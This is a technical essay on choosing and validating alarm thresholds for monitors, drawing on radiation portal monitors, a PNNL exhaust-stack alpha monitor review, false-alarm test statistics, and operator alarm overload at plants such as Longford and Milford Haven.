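Strong correlation often means that something is slowly moving the readings up and down. If the engineer can identify it, the monitor can allow for it.

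Suppose the winter variation comes mostly from a heating fan that runs half the time and stirs up dust. Readings average 25.2 with the fan on and 14.8 with it off, with a standard deviation of 3 in each state. Combined, they average 20 with a standard deviation of 6. Setting a separate threshold for each state gives lower bounds of 37.4 with the fan on and 27.0 with it off. Both are below the upper bound of 39, so each state has a usable range of thresholds without averaging readings or adding delay.

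But if a broken switch reported that the fan was off when it was on, about 27% of normal readings would exceed a threshold of 27. The monitor should use the higher threshold when the state is uncertain. State-based alarms need more logic and testing, and ISA treats them as an advanced method, separate from basic alarm design.

Another option is to adjust the signal directly. The outlet temperatures of the two coolers described earlier depend on the weather, so the coolers would probably need an alarm on the difference between the outlet and outdoor temperatures. Similarly, a stack monitor can subtract an estimate of the radioactivity from radon.

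### Natural radioactivity in cargo

Portal monitors at border crossings are meant to detect nuclear material, but ceramic tiles, fertilisers, granite and kitty litter can also set them off because they contain small amounts of uranium, thorium or other natural radioactive substances. Weier, O'Brien and colleagues (2004) distinguish these "nuisance" alarms from false alarms, which are due to random variation. A second measurement usually clears up a false alarm but not a nuisance alarm, because the material is just as radioactive the second time.

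Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence FY 2016 Data Analysis Annual Report* (2017) covers 88.7 million passages through portal monitors in 37 countries. Of these, 0.86% set off an alarm, or roughly 760,000 in a year. The rate was 1.57% at seaports, 0.59% at vehicle crossings and 0.08% at airports, where passengers carry little radioactive material. These figures include every cause of alarm, but real smuggling is so rare that nearly all the alarms must have been innocent. Whether a site can cope with a given alarm rate depends on its traffic. The laboratory notes that a 5% rate means three alarms a day in a lane with 60 vehicles a day and 50 in a lane with 1,000.

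Raising the threshold until tiles no longer trigger it would also hide a weak source. Large vehicles make this worse because they block some of the natural radiation from the road. Suppose the detector registers 1,000 counts in an empty lane and a truck blocks 200 of them. If uranium in the truck adds 150 counts, the total is 950, so no threshold above the normal background would detect it.

Comparing counts at different energies solves this. Uranium and plutonium give off relatively more low-energy gamma radiation than natural materials do. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 background counts are at low energy and 400 are at high energy, a ratio of 1.5. Tiles that increased both by half would leave the ratio at 1.5. A truck that blocked a fifth of both would also leave it at 1.5, with 480 low-energy counts and 320 high-energy counts. If the truck carried uranium that added 150 counts, all at low energy,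 the ratio would be 630 to 320, or about 2.0.

Geelhood and colleagues compared the two approaches using records of real vehicles, to which they added the calculated signal of a small hidden source. They set both methods to the same false alarm rate, which the paper does not state. The method based on total counts needed a threshold 18.5 standard deviations above the background. It detected only 23% of sources that added 2,000 counts per second at their closest point, and almost none that were half as strong. The energy-based method needed a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations and detected 100% of the stronger sources and 91% of the weaker ones. The comparison is fair because both methods were tested on the same traffic, but simulated sources can't show how well either would find uranium that a smuggler had shielded.

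Results in the field have been good but uneven. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) describes new settings that rely more on the radiation's energy and that analysts adjusted to each monitor's usual cargo. Alarms fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings, a total reduction of more than 230,000 a year. The laboratory, which developed the settings, also reports that they detect threats better, but gives no figures.

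*Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that some busy ports had too many nuisance alarms for officers to run the monitors remotely. The government planned to buy new monitors that might produce up to 99% fewer. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reported that the new monitors had instead produced more nuisance alarms than the old ones in tests. Customs officials partly blamed a requirement to detect threats they considered improbable, though the office buying the monitors disagreed. The customs officials also told GAO that machine-learning software had cut nuisance alarms from existing monitors tenfold at one port.

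### Baselines that adapt

An adaptive baseline adjusts to recent readings, so the engineer does not need to know why the signal varies. The discharge monitor might compare each reading with the average of the previous 24 hours and raise an alert if the difference is too large. This would remove the effect of slow seasonal changes.

Comparing each reading with the 24-hour average would also hide slow faults. If a leak raised the discharge by 1 unit a day, the average would rise at the same rate, only half a unit behind, so the readings would never look unusual. After 40 days, the discharge would reach the permit limit of 60 without triggering an alert.

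One safeguard is a second alert with a fixed threshold. Because the leak is slow, this alert can use a daily average, which has much less random variation. A threshold of 25 units on the daily average would detect the leak within six days. The engineer can also require approval before the baseline moves beyond a set limit, and freeze it while an alert is under investigation.

Portal monitors have a similar safeguard, a fault warning that appears when background radiation is too high. *Operational Guidelines for Use of Radiation Portal Monitors in Nuclear Facilities* tells testers to check it by gradually moving a radioactive source towards the monitor, without triggering the vehicle sensor, until the warning appears. Other adaptive monitors need the same kind of test, with the reading rising slowly enough for the baseline to follow.

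### Changing the plant or the response

If no treatment of the readings works, the engineer can change the quantities behind the two bounds. For single readings with a standard deviation of 6, any of these changes would be enough:

- **A faster response.** Cutting it from 15 minutes to 9 would raise the upper bound to 45, just above the lower bound of 44.4. Written instructions and a remotely controlled damper might save the six minutes.
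- **A slower fault.** A third filter that halved the rate of rise to 0.5 units a minute would raise the upper bound to 46.5.
- **Lower normal operation.** Changing filters earlier might reduce the average discharge from 20 units to 14, which would lower the lower bound to 38.4.
- **A steadier instrument.** If the monitor's own noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 and the discharge itself varies by 4, a monitor with a noise of 2 would reduce the total to about 4.5 and the lower bound to about 38.2.

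Most of the resulting ranges are less than one unit wide, so a small error in any estimate could mean that no threshold satisfies both bounds. Combining two modest changes would be safer than relying on one.

Sometimes people can remove the source of the unwanted signal. X-ray machines near portal monitors can cause false alarms, and in one example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, shielding reduced these from about 6 a day to 0.2 or 0.3. The laboratory also suggests repaving the road with a less radioactive material and keeping people from crowding around a monitor.

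An automatic shutdown is faster still. If the damper closed by itself, the response might take five minutes, with one for the reading, one for the damper and three for the duct to clear. The upper bound for the shutdown threshold would then be 49 units. With the threshold set at 47, random variation would cause a false shutdown about once every seven months if the readings were normally distributed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of stopping the plant.

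Another option is to accept more alerts and add a quick second check, as in the secondary inspection of trucks or the use of successive reviewers for AI alerts. This check adds to the response time, so it lowers the upper bound.

### When the signal cannot support an alert

An engineer should conclude that a signal can't support an alert if the range of acceptable thresholds, calculated with the measured correlation and a realistic response time, is still empty after every feasible remedy. More data won't help if harmless and dangerous conditions produce the same readings. GAO describes this problem in airborne sensors for biological weapons, where pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can give signals in the same range as a biological agent. Averaging a thousand readings would measure the signal more precisely, but wouldn't show whether pollen or a biological agent caused it.

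There may be no workable threshold for only one fault or one season. The discharge monitor can still warn of a torn filter in summer, when the standard deviation is 4. In winter, if the readings are correlated and nobody can find the cause, the plant needs another signal for that fault. The pressure difference across the filter is a good candidate because it drops when a tear lets air through more easily. The monitor can keep recording the discharge for the permit and for investigations, but the plant should switch off its winter alert and name the replacement protection in the alarm database. Otherwise, operators may continue to rely on an alert that comes too late.

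## A worked case from radiation monitoring: a laboratory exhaust stack

The discharge monitor in the earlier sections is hypothetical, but Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) runs a real one on the main exhaust stack of its Radiochemical Processing Laboratory, at the Hanford nuclear site. Staff there study nuclear fuel, treat radioactive waste and produce medical isotopes. The monitor's alarm thresholds date from 2006. Rishel and Barnett (2021), in *Analysis and Recommendation of Alpha-Beta Continuous Air Monitor Alarm Setpoints*, compared them with the dose limit and with five years of readings, and recommended keeping them. They published enough figures for a reader to check that recommendation.

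A probe in the stack draws off a small share of the exhaust and passes it through a filter 20 centimetres across, which staff change every month. Detectors count two kinds of radiation from the dust on the filter, alpha and beta particles. Plutonium gives off alpha particles and is very dangerous to inhale, so the alpha alarm has the tighter limit.

### From a dose to a count rate

US rules allow the laboratory's air emissions to give a member of the public at most 10 millirem a year. The alarm is meant to keep the dose from any single release below 2 millirem. The original calculation assumed that plutonium-239 escaped steadily for two hours at ground level, in weather among the worst 5% for dispersing it. The most exposed person outside the site would then receive 9,400 millirem for every curie released. A dose of 2 millirem therefore corresponds to a release of 2 ÷ 9,400 = 0.00021 curies,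 or 7.9 million radioactive decays a second (one curie is 37 billion decays a second).

Only a tiny part of this reaches the detector:

| Step | Decays or counts per second |
|---|---|
| Plutonium released in two hours | 7,900,000 |
| The sampler takes 22 of every 140,000 cubic feet of air | 1,240 |
| One twelfth of the release happens in the first 10 minutes | 103 |
| Half the dust sticks to the sampling tube | 52 |
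| The filter absorbs 15% of the radiation | 44 |
| The detector counts 23% of the remaining decays | 10 |

By this calculation, an alarm set at 10 alpha counts per second would sound ten minutes into the release and leave 110 minutes to stop it. The assumed two hours serve as the response time in the earlier formula for the upper bound. The laboratory set the alarm lower, at 5 counts per second, because its policy is to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. At that setting, the *implied dose*, meaning the dose from a two-hour release just large enough to trigger the alarm, was about 1 millirem.

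The same arithmetic for strontium-90, the most harmful beta emitter considered, gives 29,000 counts per second. The laboratory set the beta alarm at 250. An unpublished 1995 report had put the limits at 13 alpha counts and 570 beta counts. That report is no longer available, so nobody can check why its beta limit was about fifty times lower than 29,000.

### Radon on the filter

The 1995 calculation did not include radon, whose decay products also collect on the filter and give off alpha particles. These usually produced 3 to 5 counts per second, so the normal range reached the threshold of 5. In October 2002 a weather inversion, in which warm air traps cooler air near the ground, let radon build up and set off an alarm. In December the laboratory began a project that released radon gas, which caused several more alarms.

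These were nuisance alarms, like the ones tiles cause at a border crossing, because the radioactivity was real. A 2004 memorandum from the laboratory classed them as false alarms. Radon delivers a dose several orders of magnitude smaller than plutonium does, and no possible radon release from the building could give anyone 2 millirem.

The monitor can distinguish radon from plutonium because some of radon's decay products decay in quick succession. Bismuth-214 gives off a beta particle and becomes polonium-214, which has an even chance of giving off an alpha particle within 164 millionths of a second. Plutonium does not produce such pairs. The monitor records a pair whenever an alpha particle follows a beta particle within 190 millionths of a second (Rishel, Klein and Barnett, 2024, *PNNL OS3300 Alpha/Beta Monitoring System Software and Hardware Operations Manual*).

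Many of radon's alpha particles do not belong to a pair, so the software multiplies the pair rate by a factor. Technicians measure this factor by running the monitor on a clean filter when the air contains only natural radioactivity. In 2005 the factor was 3.14. If the filter gave 5 alpha counts and 1.5 pairs per second, the software would subtract 1.5 × 3.14 = 4.7 and attribute the remaining 0.3 counts per second to plutonium or other artificial sources.

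The right factor changes with the mixture of radon and thoron products on the filter, so the software adjusts it as the pair rate rises or falls. It also raises the factor by up to 25% for the first two and a half hours after a filter change, while the decay products settle into a steady ratio. The method does not fully correct for radon from the laboratory's own work, and this radon still causes most of the alarms.

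The software also subtracts a fixed background that technicians measure once a year, so a leak during that measurement could be counted as background. At the 2015 calibration, the background was much higher than in earlier years. Rishel, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of an Upward Trend in Background Count Rates*, traced the increase to a thorium source that was releasing radon-220 into the exhaust. Staff repackaged the source and the background fell. The release was well below the permit limits, but if the technicians had stored the new value without investigating, the software would have subtracted the leak from every later reading.

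### The 2006 software

In 2006 the laboratory installed software that converts the counts into radioactivity released, and its engineers calculated new thresholds to match. Two mistakes made the alpha alarm far less sensitive.

The first was the starting value. The 2004 memorandum had kept the alarm at 5 counts per second for artificial sources and suggested a separate alarm at 100 for all alpha particles, including those from radon. The engineers started from the 100, subtracted the background and a typical amount of radon, and assumed that the remainder would be close to 5. It was 101.55. The background was only 0.53, and the estimate for radon came out below zero:

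8 × 3.14 × (1 − 0.06 × (8 − 0.42) / 0.42) = −2.08

Here 8 is the assumed pair rate and 0.42 is the lowest pair rate during calibration. The term in brackets adjusts for a changing mixture of decay products. At the assumed rate, which is 19 times the lowest, this adjustment made the estimate negative, which is physically impossible.

Without that adjustment, the formula would have subtracted about 25 counts for radon and left 74, still far above 5. Rishel and Barnett identify the larger problem as the engineers subtracting only natural radon, when the 100 had included an allowance for radon from the laboratory's own projects. They do not comment on the negative estimate.

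The second mistake was to shorten the count from ten minutes to one without lowering the threshold. Plutonium accumulates on the filter, so a steady release that adds 5 counts per second over ten minutes adds only 0.5 counts per second in one minute. The software compares each minute with the one before, so a steady release now had to be ten times as fast to trigger the alarm.

A shorter interval made the stack's tritium alarm more sensitive, although the same kind of change made the other alarm less sensitive. According to PNNL's companion review of the tritium monitor, the threshold for the concentration in the air was originally meant for a two-hour average, but the 2006 software applied it to a five-minute average. Tritium does not accumulate in that monitor, so a brief peak that a two-hour average would have smoothed out could now set off the alarm.

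For the alpha alarm, the higher starting value multiplied the implied dose by 20.3, and the shorter count multiplied it by 10. Small changes in the detector's efficiency and the sampler's flow reduced it slightly. Overall, the implied dose rose from about 1 millirem to 186 millirem, which is 93 times the target and well above the US Department of Energy's public limit of 100 millirem a year. The beta alarm started with so much margin that its implied dose was still only 0.24 millirem.

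### Replaying five years of readings

Rishel and Barnett recalculated the alpha threshold with the calibration values for each year from 2017 to 2021. The existing threshold is a release of 70 microcuries in one minute, and the lowest of the new ones was 48, about 31% less. They then applied both to the readings from 2014 to 2018. For the alarm on air concentration, which has an equivalent pair of thresholds, they found:

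| Year | Alarm minutes, existing threshold | Alarm minutes, lowest threshold | Alarm days, existing threshold | Alarm days, lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2015 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| 2016 | 259 | 821 | 13 | 14 |
| 2017 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 2018 | 329 | 793 | 11 | 13 |

The effect of the lower threshold depends heavily on whether alarms are counted in minutes or days. In 2016 it more than tripled the alarm minutes but added only one alarm day. Days are probably the better measure of the burden on staff, because they need to find the cause of an alarm only once, however many minutes it lasts.

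Rishel and Barnett concluded that the lower threshold would lengthen alarms without revealing meaningfully more releases. But their figures also support lowering it, because doing so would reduce the implied dose by 31% and add only four alarm days in five years. The figures also don't show what happened on those four days, which may have included releases that the existing threshold missed.

The replay is better evidence about nuisance alarms than about detection. From 2016 to 2020, separate sampling put the yearly dose from the stack's alpha emissions at 3 to 5 millionths of a millirem. Readings from a period with emissions this low cannot show whether either threshold would catch a dangerous release in time.

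The replay also covered a narrow range. Every candidate started from the same 100 counts per second, so the first mistake affected them all. On the original assumptions, a 2-millirem threshold with a one-minute count would be about 0.75 microcuries, 1/64 of the lowest value tested. The replay doesn't show how many alarms that threshold would cause.

### Recalculating the dose

Having found an implied dose of 186 millirem, Rishel and Barnett replaced the assumptions behind it. They took new dose factors from a 2013 safety analysis, which covers twelve releases lasting from three minutes to two hours, some of them during fires. A fire's heat carries the plutonium upwards, so it spreads out before it reaches the nearest person, 570 metres downwind. They then used average weather, and argued for smaller losses in the filter and the sampling tube. For a two-hour release during a 10-megawatt fire,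 the effect of each change is:

| Assumption changed | Implied dose (millirem) |
|---|---|
| None | 186 |
| 2013 dose factor for the fire, weather still poor | 17.3 |
| Average weather | 2.5 |
| The filter absorbs 5% of the radiation instead of 15% | 2.3 |
| The sampling tube loses 30% of the dust instead of 50% | 1.6 |

Rishel and Barnett give the reductions for the last two changes, of about 11% and 29%, but not the resulting doses. They report only that the implied dose falls below 2 millirem. That is true of this fire, but not of most of the other releases in the 2013 analysis:

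| Release | Poor weather | Average weather | Average weather, smaller losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, no fire | 70.0 | 11.6 | 7.4 |
| 15 minutes, no fire | 59.1 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 hour, 1-megawatt fire | 33.5 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 hours, 5-megawatt fire | 21.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 hour, 10-megawatt fire | 17.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 hours, 10-megawatt fire | 17.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Only the two releases with a 10-megawatt fire meet the target. But the figures for short releases are too pessimistic, because every row assumes a total release of about 0.02 curies, the amount that would escape in two hours at the alarm threshold. A three-minute release at that rate would emit a fortieth of that amount.

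The more important gap is that the 2013 analysis does not include a two-hour release without a fire, the case closest to what the original calculation assumed. If the dose factor for 15 minutes also held for two hours, the implied dose would be about 7 millirem even after all the other changes. Rishel and Barnett's conclusion depends heavily on their claim that a fire is the only probable cause of a large release lasting that long, but they give no analysis to support this claim.

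### Was it right to keep the threshold?

There is a good case for replacing the original assumptions. They compounded caution, as described earlier, by combining some of the worst weather of the year with a ground-level release, although this monitor only samples air going up a stack. Rishel and Barnett point out that the NRC uses median weather when it assesses the environmental effects of accidents at nuclear power plants. PNNL's tritium review adds that average weather is reasonable for the tritium monitor because it performs no safety function and only gives early notice of an unusual release. If the alpha monitor has the same role, the argument applies to it too.

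But assuming average weather is much less protective than the original calculation. In the worst 5% of conditions, the two-hour release with the largest fire would still give a dose of at least 11 millirem, more than the standard for a whole year.

The order of the work is also a reason for doubt. The alpha threshold came from a mistaken calculation, and the reviewers changed the dose assumptions only after finding that this threshold missed the target by a factor of 93. Every change reduced the dose, and together they brought it just below 2 millirem in the most favourable case. The changes may each be justified, but reviewers who look for excessive caution only when a threshold fails will tend to find enough to make it pass.

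The smaller loss in the sampling tube may be too small for setting an alarm. It assumes fine dust, because the stack's exhaust first passes through two high-efficiency filters in series. Annual tests require each filter to stop at least 99.95% of particles. If both worked, only about one part in four million would get through, so more than a tonne of plutonium-239 would have to enter the filters for 0.02 curies to escape. A release large enough to reach the alarm threshold therefore almost certainly means that the filters have failed or the air has bypassed them. The dust may then not be fine, so the original 50% loss is the safer assumption. With that loss, the implied dose for the largest fire rises back to 2.3 millirem, and none of the twelve releases meets the target.

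The best argument for the existing threshold is a second alarm, which Rishel and Barnett mention only in passing. It adds up the release over three minutes and compares the total with the same 70 microcuries, so a steady release a third as fast will trigger it. This divides the implied dose by three. With failed filters and average weather, the dose would be about 0.8 millirem for the largest two-hour fire and roughly 3 millirem for a two-hour release without a fire. The existing threshold is therefore defensible if average weather is the right standard and a long release without a fire is not credible. On the original assumptions, the implied dose would still be 62 millirem.

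Lowering the one-minute threshold enough to meet the original target would have been impractical. The alarm would have sounded whenever the count rate rose by about 1.1 counts per second from one minute to the next. If radon produced 5 alpha counts per second and about one pair for every three alpha counts, random variation alone would cause about 40 false alarms a day.

Restoring the ten-minute count would solve that problem. Ten times as much plutonium would collect between counts, so the threshold could go back to about 10 counts per second. The difference between two counts would vary randomly with a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so this variation would almost never cause a false alarm. The alert might come half an hour after the release began, which is acceptable if the release lasts two hours. The one-minute alarm could stay in place for faster releases.

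With both alarms, the laboratory could meet the 2-millirem target without relying on a fire or on average weather. Radon from its own projects would probably still set off the ten-minute alarm, perhaps too often for staff to tolerate. The readings from 2014 to 2018 could show how often, but the review did not test a ten-minute count.

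## Testing a threshold and keeping it valid in service

A calculated threshold needs to be tested for false alarms and for detection before anyone relies on it. If PNNL had tested its 2006 software with a simulated release giving a dose of 2 millirem, the alpha alarm would have stayed silent and the engineers could have found their mistake at once. The threshold also needs regular checks afterwards, because instruments age, plants change and operators stop trusting alarms that are usually false.

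### Proving a false alarm rate

Suppose a buyer wants proof that a portal monitor raises a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 1,000 vehicles. If testers run *n* independent passes without a radioactive source and the monitor never sounds, they can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred clean passes show only that the rate is below about 3%, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 passes. The arithmetic is the same as for the order-statistic bound, but here the engineer has already chosen the threshold, perhaps by assuming a normal distribution, and the fresh readings test that assumption.

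Leber and Pibida (2020), in *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems*, a NIST technical note, extend the method to tests in which some alarms occur. The testers start by assuming that the monitor does not meet the requirement and look for evidence that it does. Before the first pass, they set the number of passes and the maximum number of false alarms they will accept. The *consumer risk* is the chance of accepting a monitor that breaks the requirement, and the *producer risk* is the chance of rejecting one that meets it.

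The first two columns below are Leber and Pibida's figures for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a consumer risk of 5%. The other two follow from the binomial formula they use:

| False alarms accepted | Passes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |
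| 10 | 16,959 | 77% | almost 100% |

A monitor ten times better than the buyer requires would still fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time, so a failure does not prove that a monitor is bad. Buyers who want a consumer risk of 1% instead of 5% need at least 4,603 passes.

Each alarm during the test raises the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate. After 3,000 passes, the bound is 1 in 1,000 with no alarms, about 1 in 630 with one and about 1 in 480 with two. If testers who had planned to accept no alarms respond to one by extending the test to 4,742 passes and applying the second row of the table, they give a bad monitor two chances to pass. For a monitor right at the limit, the chance of acceptance would rise from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension would raise it again. Repeating the same test on an unchanged monitor also gives it extra chances to pass. The testers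 should record a failure, then find and correct the cause before testing again.

For monitors that run continuously, Leber and Pibida count hours instead of passes. A common American requirement is no more than one false alarm in two hours, which can be demonstrated by six hours without an alarm. Showing that the discharge monitor stays within its allowed rate of one false alarm in 30 days is much harder, because it takes 90 days without an alarm or 142 days with only one. With the threshold at 37.5 units, the monitor's true false-alarm rate would be only about a quarter of the allowed rate, yet it would fail the 90-day test more than half the time.

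If the plant has a year of stored normal readings that the engineer didn't use to set the threshold, a computer can test the threshold on them in seconds, so the engineer doesn't have to wait for new ones. The year's record can contain up to six false alarms and still show that the threshold meets its monthly budget. The discharge monitor would pass this test about 96% of the time.

The test must also cover the conditions in which the monitor will run. Testers can simulate 3,000 empty passes of four seconds each in under three and a half hours, but the result then applies only to the background radiation of a single afternoon. That afternoon would probably not include a weather inversion like the one that set off PNNL's stack alarm.

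### Testing detection

Engineers also need to show that a monitor responds to real events, because one with a disconnected sensor would pass any false-alarm test. They can do this in three ways, none of which is a complete test.

A *check source* is a small piece of radioactive material of known strength that a technician holds near the detector. It tests the detector and its electronics, but not whatever carries the contamination to the detector, so on PNNL's stack it would not reveal a blocked sampling tube.

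An engineer can instead inject a fault by adding a calculated signal to normal readings, as Geelhood and colleagues did with records of real trucks. This is easy enough to repeat hundreds of times with faults of different sizes and speeds, but it does not test the sensor.

Replayed incidents have the true shape of a fault, but most plants have few incidents to replay, and the archive will mostly contain those that somebody noticed. A replay of ordinary operation, like the one for PNNL's stack, can't test detection.

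Leber and Pibida's tables also work for detection if misses are counted instead of false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 95% of events, a tester needs 59 detections in 59 test events, or 92 in 93.

Those events must be the size that matters, because almost any working monitor detects a large enough signal. Suppose the discharge monitor's threshold should be 37.5 but someone has typed 50 by mistake. Technicians test it with puffs of dust that each affect one reading, whose standard deviation is 4:

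| Average reading during the puff | Chance of an alert, threshold 37.5 | Chance of an alert, threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 35% | less than 0.1% |
| 40 | 73% | 0.6% |
| 44 | 95% | 7% |
| 60 | almost 100% | 99% |

A technician who tested only with puffs of 60 would almost certainly pass the monitor that has the wrong threshold. Ten puffs of 44 would expose the mistake, because about one of them would raise an alert, instead of the nine or ten expected with the right threshold. Testers should use several sizes, including some close to the threshold, and expect the monitor to miss some of the smallest puffs.

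Response time needs a separate test. A technician can make the reading climb by 1 unit a minute, as a torn filter would, and measure how long the control room takes to bring the discharge down. The drill should be unannounced, because an operator who expects an alarm will notice it sooner. If the response took 20 minutes instead of 15, the upper bound would fall from 39 to 34, below the lower bound of 36.3, and the threshold would no longer be valid even though the monitor worked perfectly.

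### How many alarms an operator can handle

Operators have to respond to every alarm on their console. A thousand alarms that each met the discharge monitor's budget of one false alarm a month could together produce 33 false alarms a day.

The most widely used targets for the total load come from ISA-18.2 and from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines them into a scale for each operator console:

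| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long time, such as 24 hours | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

An *alarm flood* begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. The target of one alarm in ten minutes reflects the time an operator needs to assess a problem, act and see the process recover.

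Many plants have had far more alarms than these targets allow. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. The institute credits the comparison to Matrikon, a software company, and does not describe the sample, so the averages are only a rough guide.

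Kim VanCamp, who worked for Emerson and served on the ISA-18.2 committee, gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. But VanCamp acknowledges in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the published targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees and need more research into how operators perform. The figures above come from earlier editions of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems*, now in its fourth edition (2024).

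Average alarm rates also hide the worst periods. VanCamp describes a console that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under the plant's action limit of 18, but spent long stretches at unacceptable rates. In badly performing systems, the peak often exceeds 250 alarms in ten minutes.

### What overload does to the response

On 25 September 1998, explosions at a gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to the Energy Institute's summary, operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. During one incident there were 8,500, at 12 a minute, which left an operator five seconds for each. Investigators also found that operators habitually ran the plant beyond its alarm setpoints.

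Longford's daily alarm load was two to three times EEMUA's recommended figure but less than a third of the Energy Institute's average for oil and gas. Many other plants presumably had more alarms without an explosion, so the load alone can't explain the accident. But it helps explain why the alarms gave so little protection, because an operator who has learned to ignore hundreds of alarms a day can't easily recognise the one that matters.

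Too many alarms can do harm even when the alarms are true. Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion of 24 July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The displays gave operators no overview of the process, and the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

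The operators at Milford Haven needed to find one stuck valve among the many alarms that a real disturbance had caused. Lowering the false alarm rate in normal operation would have helped them little. An engineer should also replay a serious upset through the whole alarm system and count the alarms that reach each operator. VanCamp's ideal is one alarm for each abnormal event. When a pump fails, for instance, the low-flow and low-pressure alarms that follow give the operator no useful information.

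Outside process plants, Leber and Pibida cite medical research that attributes patient deaths to *alarm fatigue*, in which staff become desensitised to alarms and stop responding. The Energy Institute warns that operators facing as few as 10 alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for the cause another way. This evidence, which comes mainly from accidents and professional experience, shows convincingly that overloaded people miss alarms, but it doesn't establish how much worse their response gets with each additional false alarm.

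### Signs that a threshold has gone bad

A *chattering* alarm switches on and off repeatedly. VanCamp gives three or more activations in a minute as the usual criterion. The likely causes are a threshold too close to normal readings, a missing deadband or delay, or a failing sensor. To tell them apart, the engineer can plot the readings around the alarm and compare them with the baseline. If the average is unchanged but the spread has grown, a failing sensor is the most likely cause. If the average has moved towards the threshold, something in the process has probably changed, and a wider deadband would only make that change harder to see.

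A few such alarms can account for most of the total. In a petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. This reduced the average rate by 26%, from about one a minute, but still left more than 1,000 alarms a day. Stopping only the nine worst would have left about 216 a day if nothing else had changed.

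A *standing* alarm stays on because the condition behind it persists. It may belong to idle equipment, to a part of the process that no longer exists or to a repair that nobody has made. Too wide a deadband can also keep an alarm on long after the fault has cleared. The engineer should look up why the alarm exists and check whether its condition is present, since the fault may be real, as it was in the reactor bypass pipe described earlier. VanCamp warns that event logs can miss standing alarms that began before the log or have not yet ended, so someone should also check the list of active alarms.

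Operators often silence an alarm because it is a nuisance or the equipment is under repair. The alarm then disappears from the list of standing alarms while the condition remains, which can make the statistics look better. At each shift change, the supervisor can review every silenced alarm, with the reason, the person responsible and the time it will come back on. If an alarm protects against a serious event, the supervisor should also confirm that something else is providing that protection.

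Operators may close every alert from a monitor without acting because the alert has no useful response, which breaks HSE's principle that every alarm should have a defined response. Nearly all the alerts may also be false, or the operators may have stopped investigating them. To check, a second person can investigate a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first person's conclusion. If one alert in 50 used to be real according to the plant's records, the chance of 300 false ones in a row is about 0.2%, so a run that long suggests that either the events have become rarer or the operators are missing them.

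Long silence is the easiest warning sign to overlook, because a broken monitor and a safe plant can look the same from the control room. Operators can check a silence against the expected number of false alarms. With a threshold of 36.3, the discharge monitor should produce about one false alarm a month, so the chance of six months without an alarm would be only 0.25% if nothing had changed. With a threshold of 37.5, the chance would be about 21%, so the same silence would not be suspicious.

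The readings below the threshold are more informative. In nine months out of ten, the highest normal reading should be between about 35 and 39 units. If last month's highest was 30, the monitor has probably lost sensitivity or the air is no longer reaching it. A detection test can confirm the fault. For an AI monitor, reviewers can also sample the traffic it did not flag.

### Who may move a threshold

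ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) says that even a good alarm system may deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, or if nobody enforces a policy for managing changes. ISA distinguishes three kinds of check. Monitoring measures performance, often continuously. Assessment compares the results with the plant's goals, and an audit also examines working practices, including how people approve changes.

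Operators should be able to propose a new threshold, since they know which alarms are useless. They should not set it alone, because they deal with the false alarms while much of the harm from a miss falls on people outside the plant. A sensible arrangement is for the engineer responsible for the operational limit to recalculate both bounds and for a manager accountable for safety to approve the change. Operators can still *shelve* a nuisance alarm, which hides it temporarily, if the control system brings it back after a set time.

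The proposal should state which bound has moved and why. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests working out how the past month or year of alarms would have looked with the proposed change in place. This shows how many alarms the change would remove, but not whether any of them were necessary warnings. The engineer should therefore investigate the alarms that would disappear and repeat the detection test close to the new threshold. If the change is approved, the alarm database should include the new value, the evidence and the next review date.

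Suppose the discharge monitor's average reading rises from 20 to 24 over a year, with a standard deviation of 4. At a threshold of 37.5, false alarms increase from about one every four months to 16 a month. The operators ask for a higher threshold, and the new baseline gives a lower bound of 40.3. But the permit and the response time have not changed, so the upper bound is still 39, and data about normal readings cannot justify a threshold above it.

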